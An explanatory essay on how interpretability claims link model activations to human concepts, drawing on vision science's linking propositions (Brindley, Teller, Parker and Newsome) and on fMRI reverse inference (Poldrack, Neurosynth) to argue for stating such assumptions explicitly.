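# Reporting standards for interpretability claims that link model activations to human concepts

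## What a linking assumption is

Interpretability research tries to work out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the computation it learns, which is stored as a mass of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers measure the network's internal numbers while it runs and try to describe them in human terms. They have reported that language models contain representations of sentiment, refusal, deception and many other concepts.

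Every claim that links model activations to a human concept relies on a linking assumption, which states that a particular pattern of activity stands for that concept. Vision scientists, who met the problem well before language models existed, call these statements linking propositions or linking hypotheses, and other authors call them bridging assumptions. Interpretability papers often leave the statement out. Readers need some idea of what researchers measure before they can consider whether papers should be required to include it.

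### Activations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own list of activations, typically several thousand numbers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to its numbers, so the list after layer ten is the sum of the starting list and the outputs of the first ten layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and much of their work focuses on it.

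A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and one can measure how far the point lies along any direction. Directions became important because single neurons proved hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned components in activation space, and often name each one after a concept.

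### Five methods and their outputs

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept label from activations. Researchers run labelled texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, through the network, record the activations at one layer and train the classifier on them. A linear probe computes a score for each text, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned in training. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on a test set. High accuracy means that the label can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

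A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. The standard training objective penalises both the error in the rewritten activations and the total amount of feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given input. The output is a short list of active features with their strengths. These features are numbered but not named, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

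In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, such as "the film was wonderful" and "the film was dreadful", and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. They choose a measure of the output, such as how much higher the model scores the word "positive" than "negative", and subtract its value with the patch from its value without the patch. This gives one number for the part of the network they patched.

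In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to a model's activations while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. The activations h become h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average on texts that don't. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method to build a well-known refusal direction from requests that a model refused and requests that it answered. With it, they could make models more or less likely to refuse.

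Causal abstraction requires more of the researcher, who writes down a small causal model with a few variables and claims that the network's internal states correspond to those variables under intervention. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers first adds the first two. The researcher runs the network on 5 + 3 + 6, takes the activity that supposedly holds the 8, and inserts it into a run on 1 + 2 + 4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 12 instead of 7. The result is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the small model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network's low-level details, and they use the same mathematical language for patching, sparse autoencoders and steering.

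Researchers name the concept at different stages in these methods, but the name never comes from the calculation itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes research that starts with a network's components and looks for their roles from research that starts with a concept and looks for a matching component. Someone training a probe chooses a concept such as "sentiment" before measuring anything. With a sparse autoencoder, the name is chosen last, when someone reads the texts that activate a feature.

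### One sentence taken apart

A paper might claim that "the model represents sentiment in this direction" based on a linear probe trained on film reviews. Such a claim has four parts.

1. The activity measured: residual-stream activations at layer 15, averaged over the tokens of each review.
2. The score computed from it: the weighted sum w·h + b, one number per review.
3. The concept named: sentiment.
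4. The linking assumption: that this number stands for the sentiment of the review.

A competent methods section gives the activity and the score, which a reader needs to repeat the measurement. It usually names the concept in a single word, which here could mean the critic's opinion of the film, the mood of the events in the plot, or just the density of words like "superb". A dataset can distinguish these meanings only if it includes cases such as a delighted review of a harrowing film. The reader generally has to supply the linking assumption.

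Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument that a probe's accuracy can't establish that its score measures the target concept. Let T be the target concept, worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let N be a nuisance attribute, also 0 or 1, that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Suppose one score equals T and another equals T + 0.5N. Under the second score, inputs with the concept get 1 or 1.5 and inputs without it get 0 or 0.5. Every positive case still ranks above every negative one, so both scores separate the classes perfectly, even though the second score changes whenever N changes and T stays the same.

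Klein also found the effect in real models. The target was what a restaurant review conveyed about the service, and the nuisance was what it conveyed about the food. The two agreed in 90 per cent of the training data. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which people had changed only the verdict on the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, this change shifted the "service" scores of probes statistically tied for the best accuracy by 54 to 83 per cent of the average gap between bad-service and good-service reviews. With training data in which food and service were unrelated, the shift among near-best probes fell to between 2 and 28 per cent. The study covers only two mid-sized models and edits that passed a filter, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere, but the algebraic result does not depend on them.

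### Two assumptions that are easy to confuse

A linking assumption concerns what a model's internal activity means. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment's result to establish the causal claim drawn from it. The term "identification assumption" comes from econometrics, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should adopt the field's habit of stating such conditions openly. For example, researchers using activation patching must assume that the copied activity does not activate a normally inactive route through the network. If it does, the output will change, but the change will reveal little about how the network ordinarily works.

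Researchers can meet every condition of that sort and still label what they found with the wrong concept. Suppose a company runs a language model that answers customers' messages and hands some of them over to a human agent. Researchers want to know what triggers the handover. They write two hundred angry messages and two hundred calm ones, then subtract the average activations of the calm set from those of the angry set to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations for calm messages raises the handover rate from one in twenty to nine in ten. Removing it from the activations for angry messages stops the handovers. Suppose the experiment also satisfies everything a specialist in causal inference might demand: the intervention disturbs nothing else, it doesn't activate a normally idle pathway, and the effect holds on new messages of the same kind. The researchers write that the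 model represents anger in this direction.

But nearly all the angry messages demanded a refund, because the researchers assumed angry customers would want one, and the calm ones asked about opening hours. The direction therefore tracks refund requests, so a polite request for money back scores high and a furious message about a rude delivery driver scores low. The direction does cause the handover, but it is misnamed, and a manager who used the score to find angry customers would miss the one complaining about the driver.

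Conversely, a direction might track anger accurately, whether the subject is refunds or drivers, while a flawed patching experiment leads researchers to believe that the direction affects the model's behavior. A wrong label and a flawed experiment are separate problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

A method with a mathematical guarantee also needs a linking assumption. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. A theorem guarantees that, under its assumptions, the method recovers whatever varied between the samples, up to reordering and rescaling. It recovers sentiment if the differences in the training pairs reflect what people mean by sentiment. That condition is a linking assumption about the data, and someone has to defend it by looking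 at the data.

The two kinds of assumption sometimes overlap. Lin and Liu list monosemanticity, the condition that each feature corresponds to one coherent concept, as an identification assumption for sparse autoencoders, but it is also at least half a claim about meaning. Stating a condition does no harm, even if the author isn't sure which kind it is.

### What it takes for a network to have a concept

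Researchers have no agreed test for whether a network "represents" a concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben reviews the evidence that networks store human concepts in individual units and finds it unconvincing. He complains that machine-learning researchers "remain vague on what they mean by the representation of learned human concepts". He argues that this vagueness leads them to offer anecdotes when they should offer falsifiable hypotheses.

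One of Freiesleben's examples is network dissection, a method from David Bau and colleagues (2017) for matching units in image classifiers to concepts. It compares the image region where a unit is active with the region a person has marked as showing the concept, and divides the overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The threshold for a match was 0.04, and the best examples shown reached about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced the classifier's performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben reasons that if a unit represents airplanes, removing it should reduce performance by more than that.

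He proposes that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The field has since moved somewhat closer to his view. Barez and colleagues use similar criteria, defining a feature as a structure whose activation is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Most researchers also no longer focus on single units, which were his main target.

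The criteria are less useful for checking whether a direction has been given the right name. In the invented company, the direction is active on the angry messages and removing it stops the handovers, so on the researchers' own data it passes both tests as a representation of anger. Only messages that separate anger from refunds would reveal the mistake, and the researchers must think of refunds before they can collect such messages. Freiesleben acknowledges this danger with the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects, where a vector labelled "basketball" may stand for orange.

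Some concepts are also harder to define than "basketball". He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the formal definition of "lying" or "deception" in an AI system as an open question. If a paper reports a deception direction without defining deception, its readers may not agree on what counts as an instance. The network's own category may also overlap with the human one without matching it exactly. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may have concepts with no natural human description, and "sentiment" might be only the nearest available word for one of those.

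### What "required" could mean

A journal could require each paper to include a declaration of its linking and identification assumptions and what would count against them. A conference could add the declaration to its submission checklist, or reviewers could routinely ask for it.

In 2026 Lin and Liu called on the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add disclosure of identification assumptions to their checklists. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, preferred guidelines that the research community writes and keeps revising. Lin and Liu's demand applies only to causal claims. Researchers could therefore write that "the model represents sentiment in this direction", add that they meant an association, and comply without stating the assumption that links the direction to sentiment.

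## How vision science learned to write its links down

In her 1984 paper "Linking propositions", the American vision scientist Davida Teller asked authors to state their linking assumptions (*Vision Research*; reprinted in Noë and Thompson, *Vision and Mind*, 2002). Her colleagues wanted to explain what people see by describing the cells that make seeing possible, but they seldom stated how they judged whether a fact about neurons explained a fact about seeing.

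A physiologist can describe a cell's firing without mentioning the yellow patch a person sees, so explaining the yellow by the firing requires a further statement that links the two. In 1896 the German psychologist G. E. Müller published a list of such statements, which he called psychophysical axioms. One of them held that equal sensations correspond to equal processes in the brain, and vice versa. Müller's generation accepted the axioms without proof. They could not record from neurons, so they used the axioms to infer what the brain must be like from what people experienced.

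### Brindley's one general rule

By 1960 physiologists had much more direct evidence, and Giles Brindley, a British physiologist, asked what a person's report of a sensation could still contribute to testing a claim about the nervous system. He called a statement that connects the two a psychophysical linking hypothesis, and he considered only one general version rigorous: if two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the sensations that the person reports must also be indistinguishable. He suspected that this might be a truism. It amounts to saying that the brain can't recover information that the eye has lost.

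Brindley then divided observations into two classes. In a Class A observation, the person judges only whether two stimuli look the same or different. Examples are colour matches and threshold measurements, which compare a faint light with no light. In a Class B observation, the person describes a sensation or says how two different sensations are alike, for instance that a red light and a blue light are equally bright. Brindley's one rule covers Class A, but Class B needs a stronger link, and he knew of no general one that he trusted.

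Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, credit John Mollon with a rough test for telling the classes apart: an observation is Class A if one could train a pigeon to make it. A pigeon can learn to peck the longer of two lines. But if it then pecks the "longer" line in the Müller-Lyer figure, where arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, it may only have learned to peck whichever figure has the larger outline. W. S. Stiles, a physicist who studied colour vision, took the distinction so seriously that he made only Class A observations and would not even comment on how many pure hues there were.

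Brindley was less strict about particular cases. Under some lighting, people see a branching pattern called the "retinal tree", and he considered it extremely well established that this pattern is the shadow of the eye's own blood vessels. He thought researchers could establish such a link by matching very many features of the sensation to features of its supposed cause.

### Teller's families of propositions

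Teller agreed with Brindley that scientists were leaving steps in their arguments unstated, but she thought his standard excluded most of their work. By the 1980s they routinely attributed perceptual effects to individual neurons. She set out to list the links they already used and assess each one. Her term "linking proposition" covers any claim that a particular perceptual state corresponds to a particular physiological state, or that some general rule governs such correspondences.

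Most of the general propositions come in families, each with four logical forms. Let φ be a property of the neural state and ψ a property of the perception.

1. The initial proposition is φ → ψ: if the neural state has the property, so does the perception.
2. The contrapositive is not-ψ → not-φ. It is logically equivalent to the initial proposition.
3. The converse is ψ → φ. It is a separate claim, and it can be false when the initial proposition is true.
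4. The converse contrapositive is not-φ → not-ψ, which is equivalent to the converse.

Teller filled in this scheme for four families.

| Family | Initial | Contrapositive | Converse | Converse contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical neural states give identical sensations | Different sensations imply different neural states | Identical sensations imply identical neural states | Different neural states give different sensations |
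| Similarity | Similar states give similar sensations | Dissimilar sensations imply dissimilar states | Similar sensations imply similar states | Dissimilar states give dissimilar sensations |
| Mutual exclusivity | States that exclude each other give sensations that exclude each other | Compatible sensations imply compatible states | Sensations that exclude each other imply states that do so | Compatible states give compatible sensations |
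| Simplicity | Simple states give simple sensations | Non-simple sensations imply non-simple states | Simple sensations imply simple states | Non-simple states give non-simple sensations |

Whether a perceptual experiment needs the contrapositive or the converse to support a claim about neurons depends on the result. In the Identity family, if people can tell two stimuli apart, the contrapositive implies that the stimuli produced different neural states. If people can't tell them apart, researchers need the converse to conclude that the neural states were the same. That conclusion therefore rests on a weaker assumption than the first.

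Identity is the strongest family. The same flash of light never produces exactly the same neural response twice, so two identical states might never occur. Teller therefore restated the propositions in terms of states and sensations that are statistically indistinguishable over many trials. She considered the restated initial proposition and its contrapositive close to axiomatic. The converse is riskier because the visual system loses information, and two stimuli that affect the eye differently can end up looking the same. She weakened it to say that if two stimuli look the same, their signals must become indistinguishable somewhere at or before the "bridge locus", her name for the neurons, wherever they are, whose activity is the immediate basis of perception. Even this isn't logically necessary, but she knew of no case in which careful use of it had led to a false conclusion, and she proposed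 keeping it until someone found one.

Similarity propositions are less secure, though vision scientists could hardly work without them. Light from both ends of the spectrum looks reddish, so they assume that the neural codes for the two have something in common. Benham's top is a black-and-white disc that appears coloured when it spins. To explain it, scientists assume that the signals it produces resemble those from objects that really are coloured. Teller pointed out that without this assumption, it isn't clear how anyone would recognise an explanation.

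The main example of mutual exclusivity is that people do not ordinarily see a reddish green. Opponent-process theory explains this with a neural channel that can signal red or green but never both. In 1983, two researchers reported that some people did see a reddish green under highly unnatural conditions. Teller amended the proposition to allow for this. She suggested that the codes for red and green might exclude each other early in the visual system but not at the bridge locus, so an unusual stimulus could produce both sensations together. The amended version is harder to refute, since one can explain any exception by moving the exclusive stage earlier. Teller conceded that its truth was difficult to assess.

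Simplicity is mainly used in the same theory. A yellow that is neither reddish nor greenish seems simpler than an orange, and in the theory it occurs when the red–green channel is at zero. But scientists disagree about what is simple. Teller's example was the suggestion that a neural network performs a crude Fourier analysis (a breakdown of an image into regular waves), which seems simple only to people who like Fourier analysis.

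Her last general proposition, Analogy, is that if φ "looks like" ψ, then φ explains ψ. It does not have the four forms. In practice, someone plots physiological and perceptual data on comparable axes, sees that the curves have similar shapes, and concludes that one is a major cause of the other. Teller found this reasoning extremely common. It is sometimes sound. For example, the sensitivity of the dark-adapted eye to different wavelengths closely follows the absorption of light by rhodopsin, the pigment in the retina's rods, and many other facts support the connection.

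### A strong link: colour matching

The human retina has three types of cone, the receptors for colour vision. Each type is most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, but a single cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs. So a dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to can produce the same response as a brighter light at another wavelength.

Some invented numbers show how this leads to a match. Suppose that a pure yellow light produces 100 catches in the long-wavelength cones and 80 in the medium-wavelength cones. One unit of a red light produces 20 and 4, and one unit of a green light produces 30 and 36. None of the three lights has much effect on the short-wavelength cones, which can be ignored here. A mixture of r units of red and g units of green has the same effect as the yellow when

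20r + 30g = 100

4r + 36g = 80

and the solution is r = 2, g = 2. The mixture contains no light of the yellow wavelength, yet the cones respond to it exactly as they respond to the yellow. The initial Identity proposition then predicts that nobody can tell the two apart. Scientists call such pairs metamers. To show that two lights are metamers, as Morgan and colleagues stress, one has to show that people who try to distinguish them do no better than chance.

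Now suppose that someone could reliably distinguish them. By the contrapositive, the signals from the eye must have differed, so some part of the physiological account is wrong. Perhaps another type of receptor contributes, or the cones' sensitivities are not what the experimenter believed. The Identity proposition would still stand. Brindley recommended using it this way because nobody seriously doubts the link, so the result clearly tests the claim about cones.

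The argument is weaker in the other direction. Inferring from a match that the cones responded identically requires assuming the converse. That assumption was a fruitful guess, since the existence of metamers suggested that colour vision might depend on only a few types of receptor. But Morgan and colleagues mention central achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision caused by brain damage, in which a person may see no difference between two lights even though the cones respond quite differently to each.

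### A weak link: Mach bands

When a surface brightens gradually from a dark area to a light one, people see a thin dark band where the brightening begins and a thin bright band where it ends. These illusory bands are named after the physicist Ernst Mach. Physiologists have shown cats the same pattern while recording from retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. Some found that firing dipped roughly where people see the dark band and peaked roughly where they see the bright one. Textbooks offered this as the explanation.

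Teller wrote out the linking proposition that the explanation needs, namely that the firing rates across a row of ganglion cells correspond to the brightnesses a person sees across the visual field. Stating it explicitly allowed her to explain what was wrong with it.

She asked how much else about brightness it explained. If firing rate corresponds to perceived brightness, the peaks should be largest when the bands are most prominent and absent when people report no bands. The same rule should predict how bright an isolated spot looks. She then questioned the assumption that neighbouring cells respond alike. Experimenters had recorded from one cell at a time, moving the pattern across it, and assumed that a whole row of cells would respond as that one did. If neighbouring cells differ a great deal, their differences could hide the small peaks.

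Her other objection was that signals from ganglion cells pass through many further stages before perception, and the explanation works only if all those stages preserve the pattern. Teller called this the "nothing mucks it up" proviso. Authors relied on it without saying so, and she thought anyone who explains a perception by cells near the start of the pathway should say what the rest of the system must do to preserve the relationship. Without such an account, she wrote, the theory amounts to a little man in the head who looks down at the ganglion cells through a telescope and sees Mach bands. A claim that a direction in layer 15 of a language model explains the model's answer depends on the same proviso about the later layers.

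Each objection suggests a way to refute the explanation. A researcher could find a pattern that makes the cells peak but produces no visible band, show that the cells differ too much from one another, or find a later stage at which the peaks have disappeared. But as long as the explanation consists only of two curves that look alike, none of these findings would clearly count against it.

Teller made a similar case against "line detectors". Some cells in the visual cortex fire fastest when a bar of light has a particular orientation, and scientists concluded that these cells signal such bars. But a cone that is most sensitive to light of 570 nanometres is not a 570-nanometre detector, because many other lights produce the same response. She called a set of stimuli that produce the same response in a cell an equivalence class. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon had found such sets in the visual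 cortex of cats, where gratings that differed in orientation, spacing and contrast produced identical responses. The detector idea also contradicts the usual account of Mach bands, in which every firing rate carries information, not only the fastest.

Interpretability researchers make much the same assumption as people who believed in line detectors when they name a sparse autoencoder feature after the texts that activate it most. Teller advised studying what produces each level of response, using a wide range of stimuli, and this advice applies to features with little change.

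### Which links an experiment can test

In Teller's view, whether an experiment can test a linking proposition depends on the proposition's role. No single result would overturn Identity or its contrapositive, because giving them up would disrupt several sciences at once. Specific claims of the form "people perceive X whenever the set of neurons Y is in the set of states Z" can be tested. A researcher gathers the most varied stimuli possible that make people see X and an equally varied set that do not, then checks whether the neurons enter the predicted states for the first set but not the second. Anaesthesia and differences between species complicate such work, but Teller saw no special logical obstacle to it. The researchers in the invented handover experiment could not have run such a test, because their messages did not separate anger from refunds.

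Teller thought that passing the test would give an Analogy with a broad, well-established range, but that scientists would still have to judge how much the Analogy explained. She admitted that they had no good criteria for judging this.

Even unstated links affect research, because they determine which questions seem to need an answer. The image on the retina is upside down, but most vision scientists no longer ask why the world looks the right way up. They do ask how people see one continuous scene when each half of the visual field goes to a different side of the brain. Both questions rest on an assumption about what form neural activity must take for a person to see something. Scientists have rejected that assumption for the first question and accepted it for the second, with little discussion.

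### What Teller asked of authors

Teller suggested that vision scientists include in their publications "a paragraph or two making our linking propositions explicit". Authors should state the range of cases the proposition is meant to cover, its support from earlier experiments, and its consistency with other accepted propositions. They should also state their supporting assumptions, what the proposition requires of the stages between the neurons and the perception, and how it fits into the field's existing theory.

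For the Mach band experiment, such a paragraph might state the assumptions that ganglion-cell firing tracks perceived brightness for all stationary grey patterns, that the recorded cell is typical of its neighbours, and that later stages preserve the order of firing rates. A reader could then object to any of them.

She also proposed that reviewers treat explicit linking propositions as one of the marks of a good paper. She hoped that within a few years authors would have enough written-out links to cite and build on. Her own account of the previous two decades gave some reason for doubt, because Brindley's warnings had made scientists more aware of the problem but had led to few detailed discussions of particular links.

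### What later researchers did with the scheme

Where Teller had classified statements, Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, listed the evidence that should support them. They proposed seven criteria for claiming that a set of neurons plays a critical role in a perceptual event:

1. Researchers measure and analyse the neurons' responses and the subject's responses in directly comparable ways.
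2. The neurons fire differently in response to the different stimuli while the subject performs the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the precision of the subject's judgements.
4. When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, fluctuations in firing predict the subject's judgement on each occasion.
5. Direct interference with the firing, for example by electrical stimulation, changes the subject's perceptual responses.
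6. The firing does not depend on the movement that the subject makes to report the perception.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons, even temporarily, causes a measurable perceptual deficit.

Parker and Newsome called these criteria idealised and acknowledged that the technology to test some of them might not yet exist. They illustrated the first with two classic experiments. In 1942 Selig Hecht and colleagues plotted how often people detected faint flashes of different intensities. In 1947 Keffer Hartline and colleagues recorded from a single optic nerve fibre of a horseshoe crab and counted a flash as detected if the fibre fired at least a set number of impulses. The curves for people and the crab's fibre had very similar shapes. On Teller's scheme that resemblance is only an Analogy, and one between distant species, but the results can be compared rigorously because both are expressed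 as a probability of detection. Meeting the later criteria requires evidence that two similar curves can't provide.

Several of the criteria have close counterparts in interpretability. Probing addresses the second criterion, steering the fifth, and deleting a direction the seventh. But all seven concern performance on a chosen task, so neurons could meet them while responding to something that only accompanies the perception in that task's stimuli. Teller's question about range is a better way to detect this.

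In *On Building a Bridge Between Brain and Behavior*, Jeffrey Schall used the neural control of rapid eye movements to examine the conceptual and technical limits of claims that neural events correspond to behaviour. He included claims about hypothesised covert processes, which nobody can observe directly.

In 2013 the journal Visual Neuroscience dedicated a special issue to Teller and linking hypotheses. Morgan and colleagues' contribution focused on the perceptual side of the link. They asked observers to judge whether the middle of three blobs was above or below the line between the outer two, and to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. The results shifted just as they would if the blob really looked displaced, with no loss of precision. A small shift in what people report may therefore reflect how they guess rather than what they see.

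Their remedy was to show two displays, vary the offsets unpredictably, and ask which display was closer to true alignment, so that no simple guessing rule could imitate an illusion. They tried it on the Poggendorff illusion, in which a slanting line that passes behind a bar looks broken. The three authors were the observers, and they showed biases of 3.4, 4.15 and 3.9 degrees, compared with 0.67, 2.86 and 1.75 with the conventional method. The sample was small, the observers knew the hypothesis, and they couldn't explain the gap between the methods. Still, the gap suggests that anyone who links neural activity to the size of an illusion needs to state how they measured that size.

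In the same issue, Movshon (2013), one of the two scientists behind the cat recordings, criticised the bridge locus in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*. He argued that the idea suits a visual system in which information passes through a series of stages. In 1991 anatomists knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between areas of the visual cortex, but by 2012 they had found at least two thirds, so information can take a great many routes. Perception also appears to combine current signals with prior expectations, which may be stored elsewhere. The best candidate for a bridge locus was an area called MT, which is involved in seeing motion, but in some experiments people experienced motion directly counter to what MT's activity predicted. Movshon thought the brain's complexity had made the concept too vague to guide research, though he did not call it false.

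This criticism weakens some of Teller's propositions more than others. She had rescued both mutual exclusivity and the converse of Identity by referring to what happens "at or before" the bridge locus, a phrase that loses much of its meaning if the bridge locus isn't a definite place. The initial Identity proposition doesn't mention the bridge locus, and a specific claim about named neurons doesn't need to. Movshon himself described the specific, testable propositions as the core of her scheme.

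Researchers who study artificial networks have since used Teller's vocabulary. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) cite her when they explain that a neurally realistic model of vision needs linking propositions to connect its parts to behaviour.

No journal appears to have required the paragraph that Teller requested. Vision scientists adopted her terms and argued about her propositions, but authors decided for themselves whether to include the paragraph. Their experience therefore offers a good deal of guidance on what a declaration should contain, but almost no evidence of what would happen if a journal required one.

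## What brain imaging got wrong when the link was left unstated

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity in a living person's brain. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany the firing of neurons, and gives readings for many thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Researchers compare the readings from two tasks, such as reading words and looking at a cross, and call an area "active" if its readings are reliably higher in one of them.

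Psychologists wanted to use these maps to answer questions about the mind, which requires the sort of link that Teller had asked vision scientists to write down. They rarely wrote one. Critics later wrote the links down and disputed whether activity in an area reveals which mental process is occurring, and whether an area represents whatever a computer can read from it. A related dispute, mostly about animal experiments, concerns what researchers can conclude about a region when disrupting it disrupts behaviour.

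### From an active area to a mental process

In most imaging studies, researchers start with a known mental process and look for the brain areas it activates. Researchers who use reverse inference start with an active area and conclude that a mental process occurred. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of such reasoning and included his own papers in the criticism.

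In one study, people in a scanner played an economic game and could punish players who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when they did so. Other studies had found activity there during rewards, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum during pup suckling than after a dose of cocaine. They concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

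Neither conclusion follows by deduction. Reward may activate the striatum, but other things may too. The deduction needs the extra assumption that the striatum is active if and only if the animal is experiencing reward, which few neuroscientists would defend. A weaker assumption is that the striatum is much more likely to be active during reward than at other times, and Poldrack showed how to estimate how much more likely.

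Let X be the mental process and Z be activity in the area. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the process occurred, given the activity:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, or how likely the process was in this task before anyone looked at the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the area is active when the process occurs, and P(Z | not X) is how often the area is active when the process doesn't occur.

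Poldrack tested the claim that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, means a person is processing language. He searched the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
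| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, so P(Z | X) is 0.191. It was active in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, so P(Z | not X) is 0.085. For a researcher who starts out undecided, with a prior of 0.5, the rule gives

P(X | Z) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The activity therefore raises the probability of language processing from 50 to 69 per cent, and the odds from 1:1 to about 2.3:1. The ratio of new odds to old, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

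In practice, the prior is often lower than 0.5. Poldrack pointed out that researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, and those processes are less likely to have occurred. With a prior of 0.2, the same activity raises the probability only to 0.36. The database did not code the task as language in more than half of the comparisons that activated the region (199 of 365).

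The result also depends on the size of the region. A cube 4 mm wide at the same spot gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 mm wide gave 1.7. Researchers often use "Broca's area" for a region about as large as a 28 mm cube, which is larger than the one in the main calculation, so activation there probably supports a weaker inference.

These figures are rough. BrainMap sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", which may not correspond to distinct mental processes. Its entries also reflect what researchers chose to study and publish. But anyone who thinks 2.3 is too low can now identify which number in the table they dispute, which was impossible while the assumption was unstated.

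In a talk called *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack took examples from a 2007 newspaper article about how voters' brains responded to American presidential candidates. According to the article, pictures of Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region includes Broca's area, so the same activity might have suggested that the voters were thinking of words. The article also cited activity in the insula as evidence of disgust at John Edwards, but parts of the insula are active in up to 20 per cent of imaging studies.

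### Defences of reverse inference

Poldrack saw some value in reverse inference. In the 2006 paper he compared it to reasoning from evidence to a possible explanation, which scientists do all the time, and Poldrack (2008) thought it most useful for prompting further experiments. He also described how behavioural evidence could strengthen it. Joshua Greene and colleagues had inferred from brain activity that certain moral dilemmas engage emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to disapprove of it, which suggested an emotional conflict. If one accepts that reading, the delay makes emotion more probable even before one considers the scans.

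In 2013 Florian Hutzler proposed calculating the probability that brain activity reflects a given mental process within a single task. An area might respond to faces, pain and arithmetic. But if the volunteers are only comparing photographs of strangers, pain and arithmetic are unlikely, so activity there is better evidence of face processing than the area's record across all tasks suggests. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) accepted the analysis but doubted that it excused much published work. He observed that researchers almost always use reverse inference in tasks where they don't know what to expect.

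The philosopher Edouard Machery removed the prior. In his version, a researcher compares two candidate processes and asks how much more probable the activity is under one than under the other. An area that responds to dozens of processes can still help to choose between two of them, but the comparison provides no evidence about any process the researcher left out. Other defenders have suggested using networks of areas instead of single areas, in the hope that a network's activity is more specific.

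Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish two uses of reverse inference that people in these debates often confuse. In weak reverse inference, the researcher treats activity as suggesting a hypothesis worth testing. In strong reverse inference, the researcher accepts the hypothesis as the best available explanation. "Activity in the insula made us wonder about disgust" needs much less support than "the voters felt disgust", but researchers can easily slip from one to the other when they write a discussion section.

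*Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, which collects reported activations from published papers along with the terms each paper uses often. Given activity at any point in the brain, it estimates the probability of a term such as "pain", using a default prior of 0.5. Neurosynth now covers more than 14,000 studies, but it still relies on the linking assumption that frequent use of a word in a paper indicates that the corresponding process occurred in participants during scanning.

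In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the middle of the brain, is selective for pain. They compared pain with executive control, conflict and salience, and wrote that only pain could be reliably inferred from activity there. Tal Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, objected that three alternatives were too few to show selectivity. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also checked pain against more than 3,000 other terms, but Yarkoni argued in *Still not selective* that they had used the wrong statistic. They had compared Z-scores, which increase with the amount of data as well as with the strength of an association. A high Z-score is good evidence that activity and pain are associated, but the association may be weak. Inferring pain from activity requires the probability of pain given that activity.

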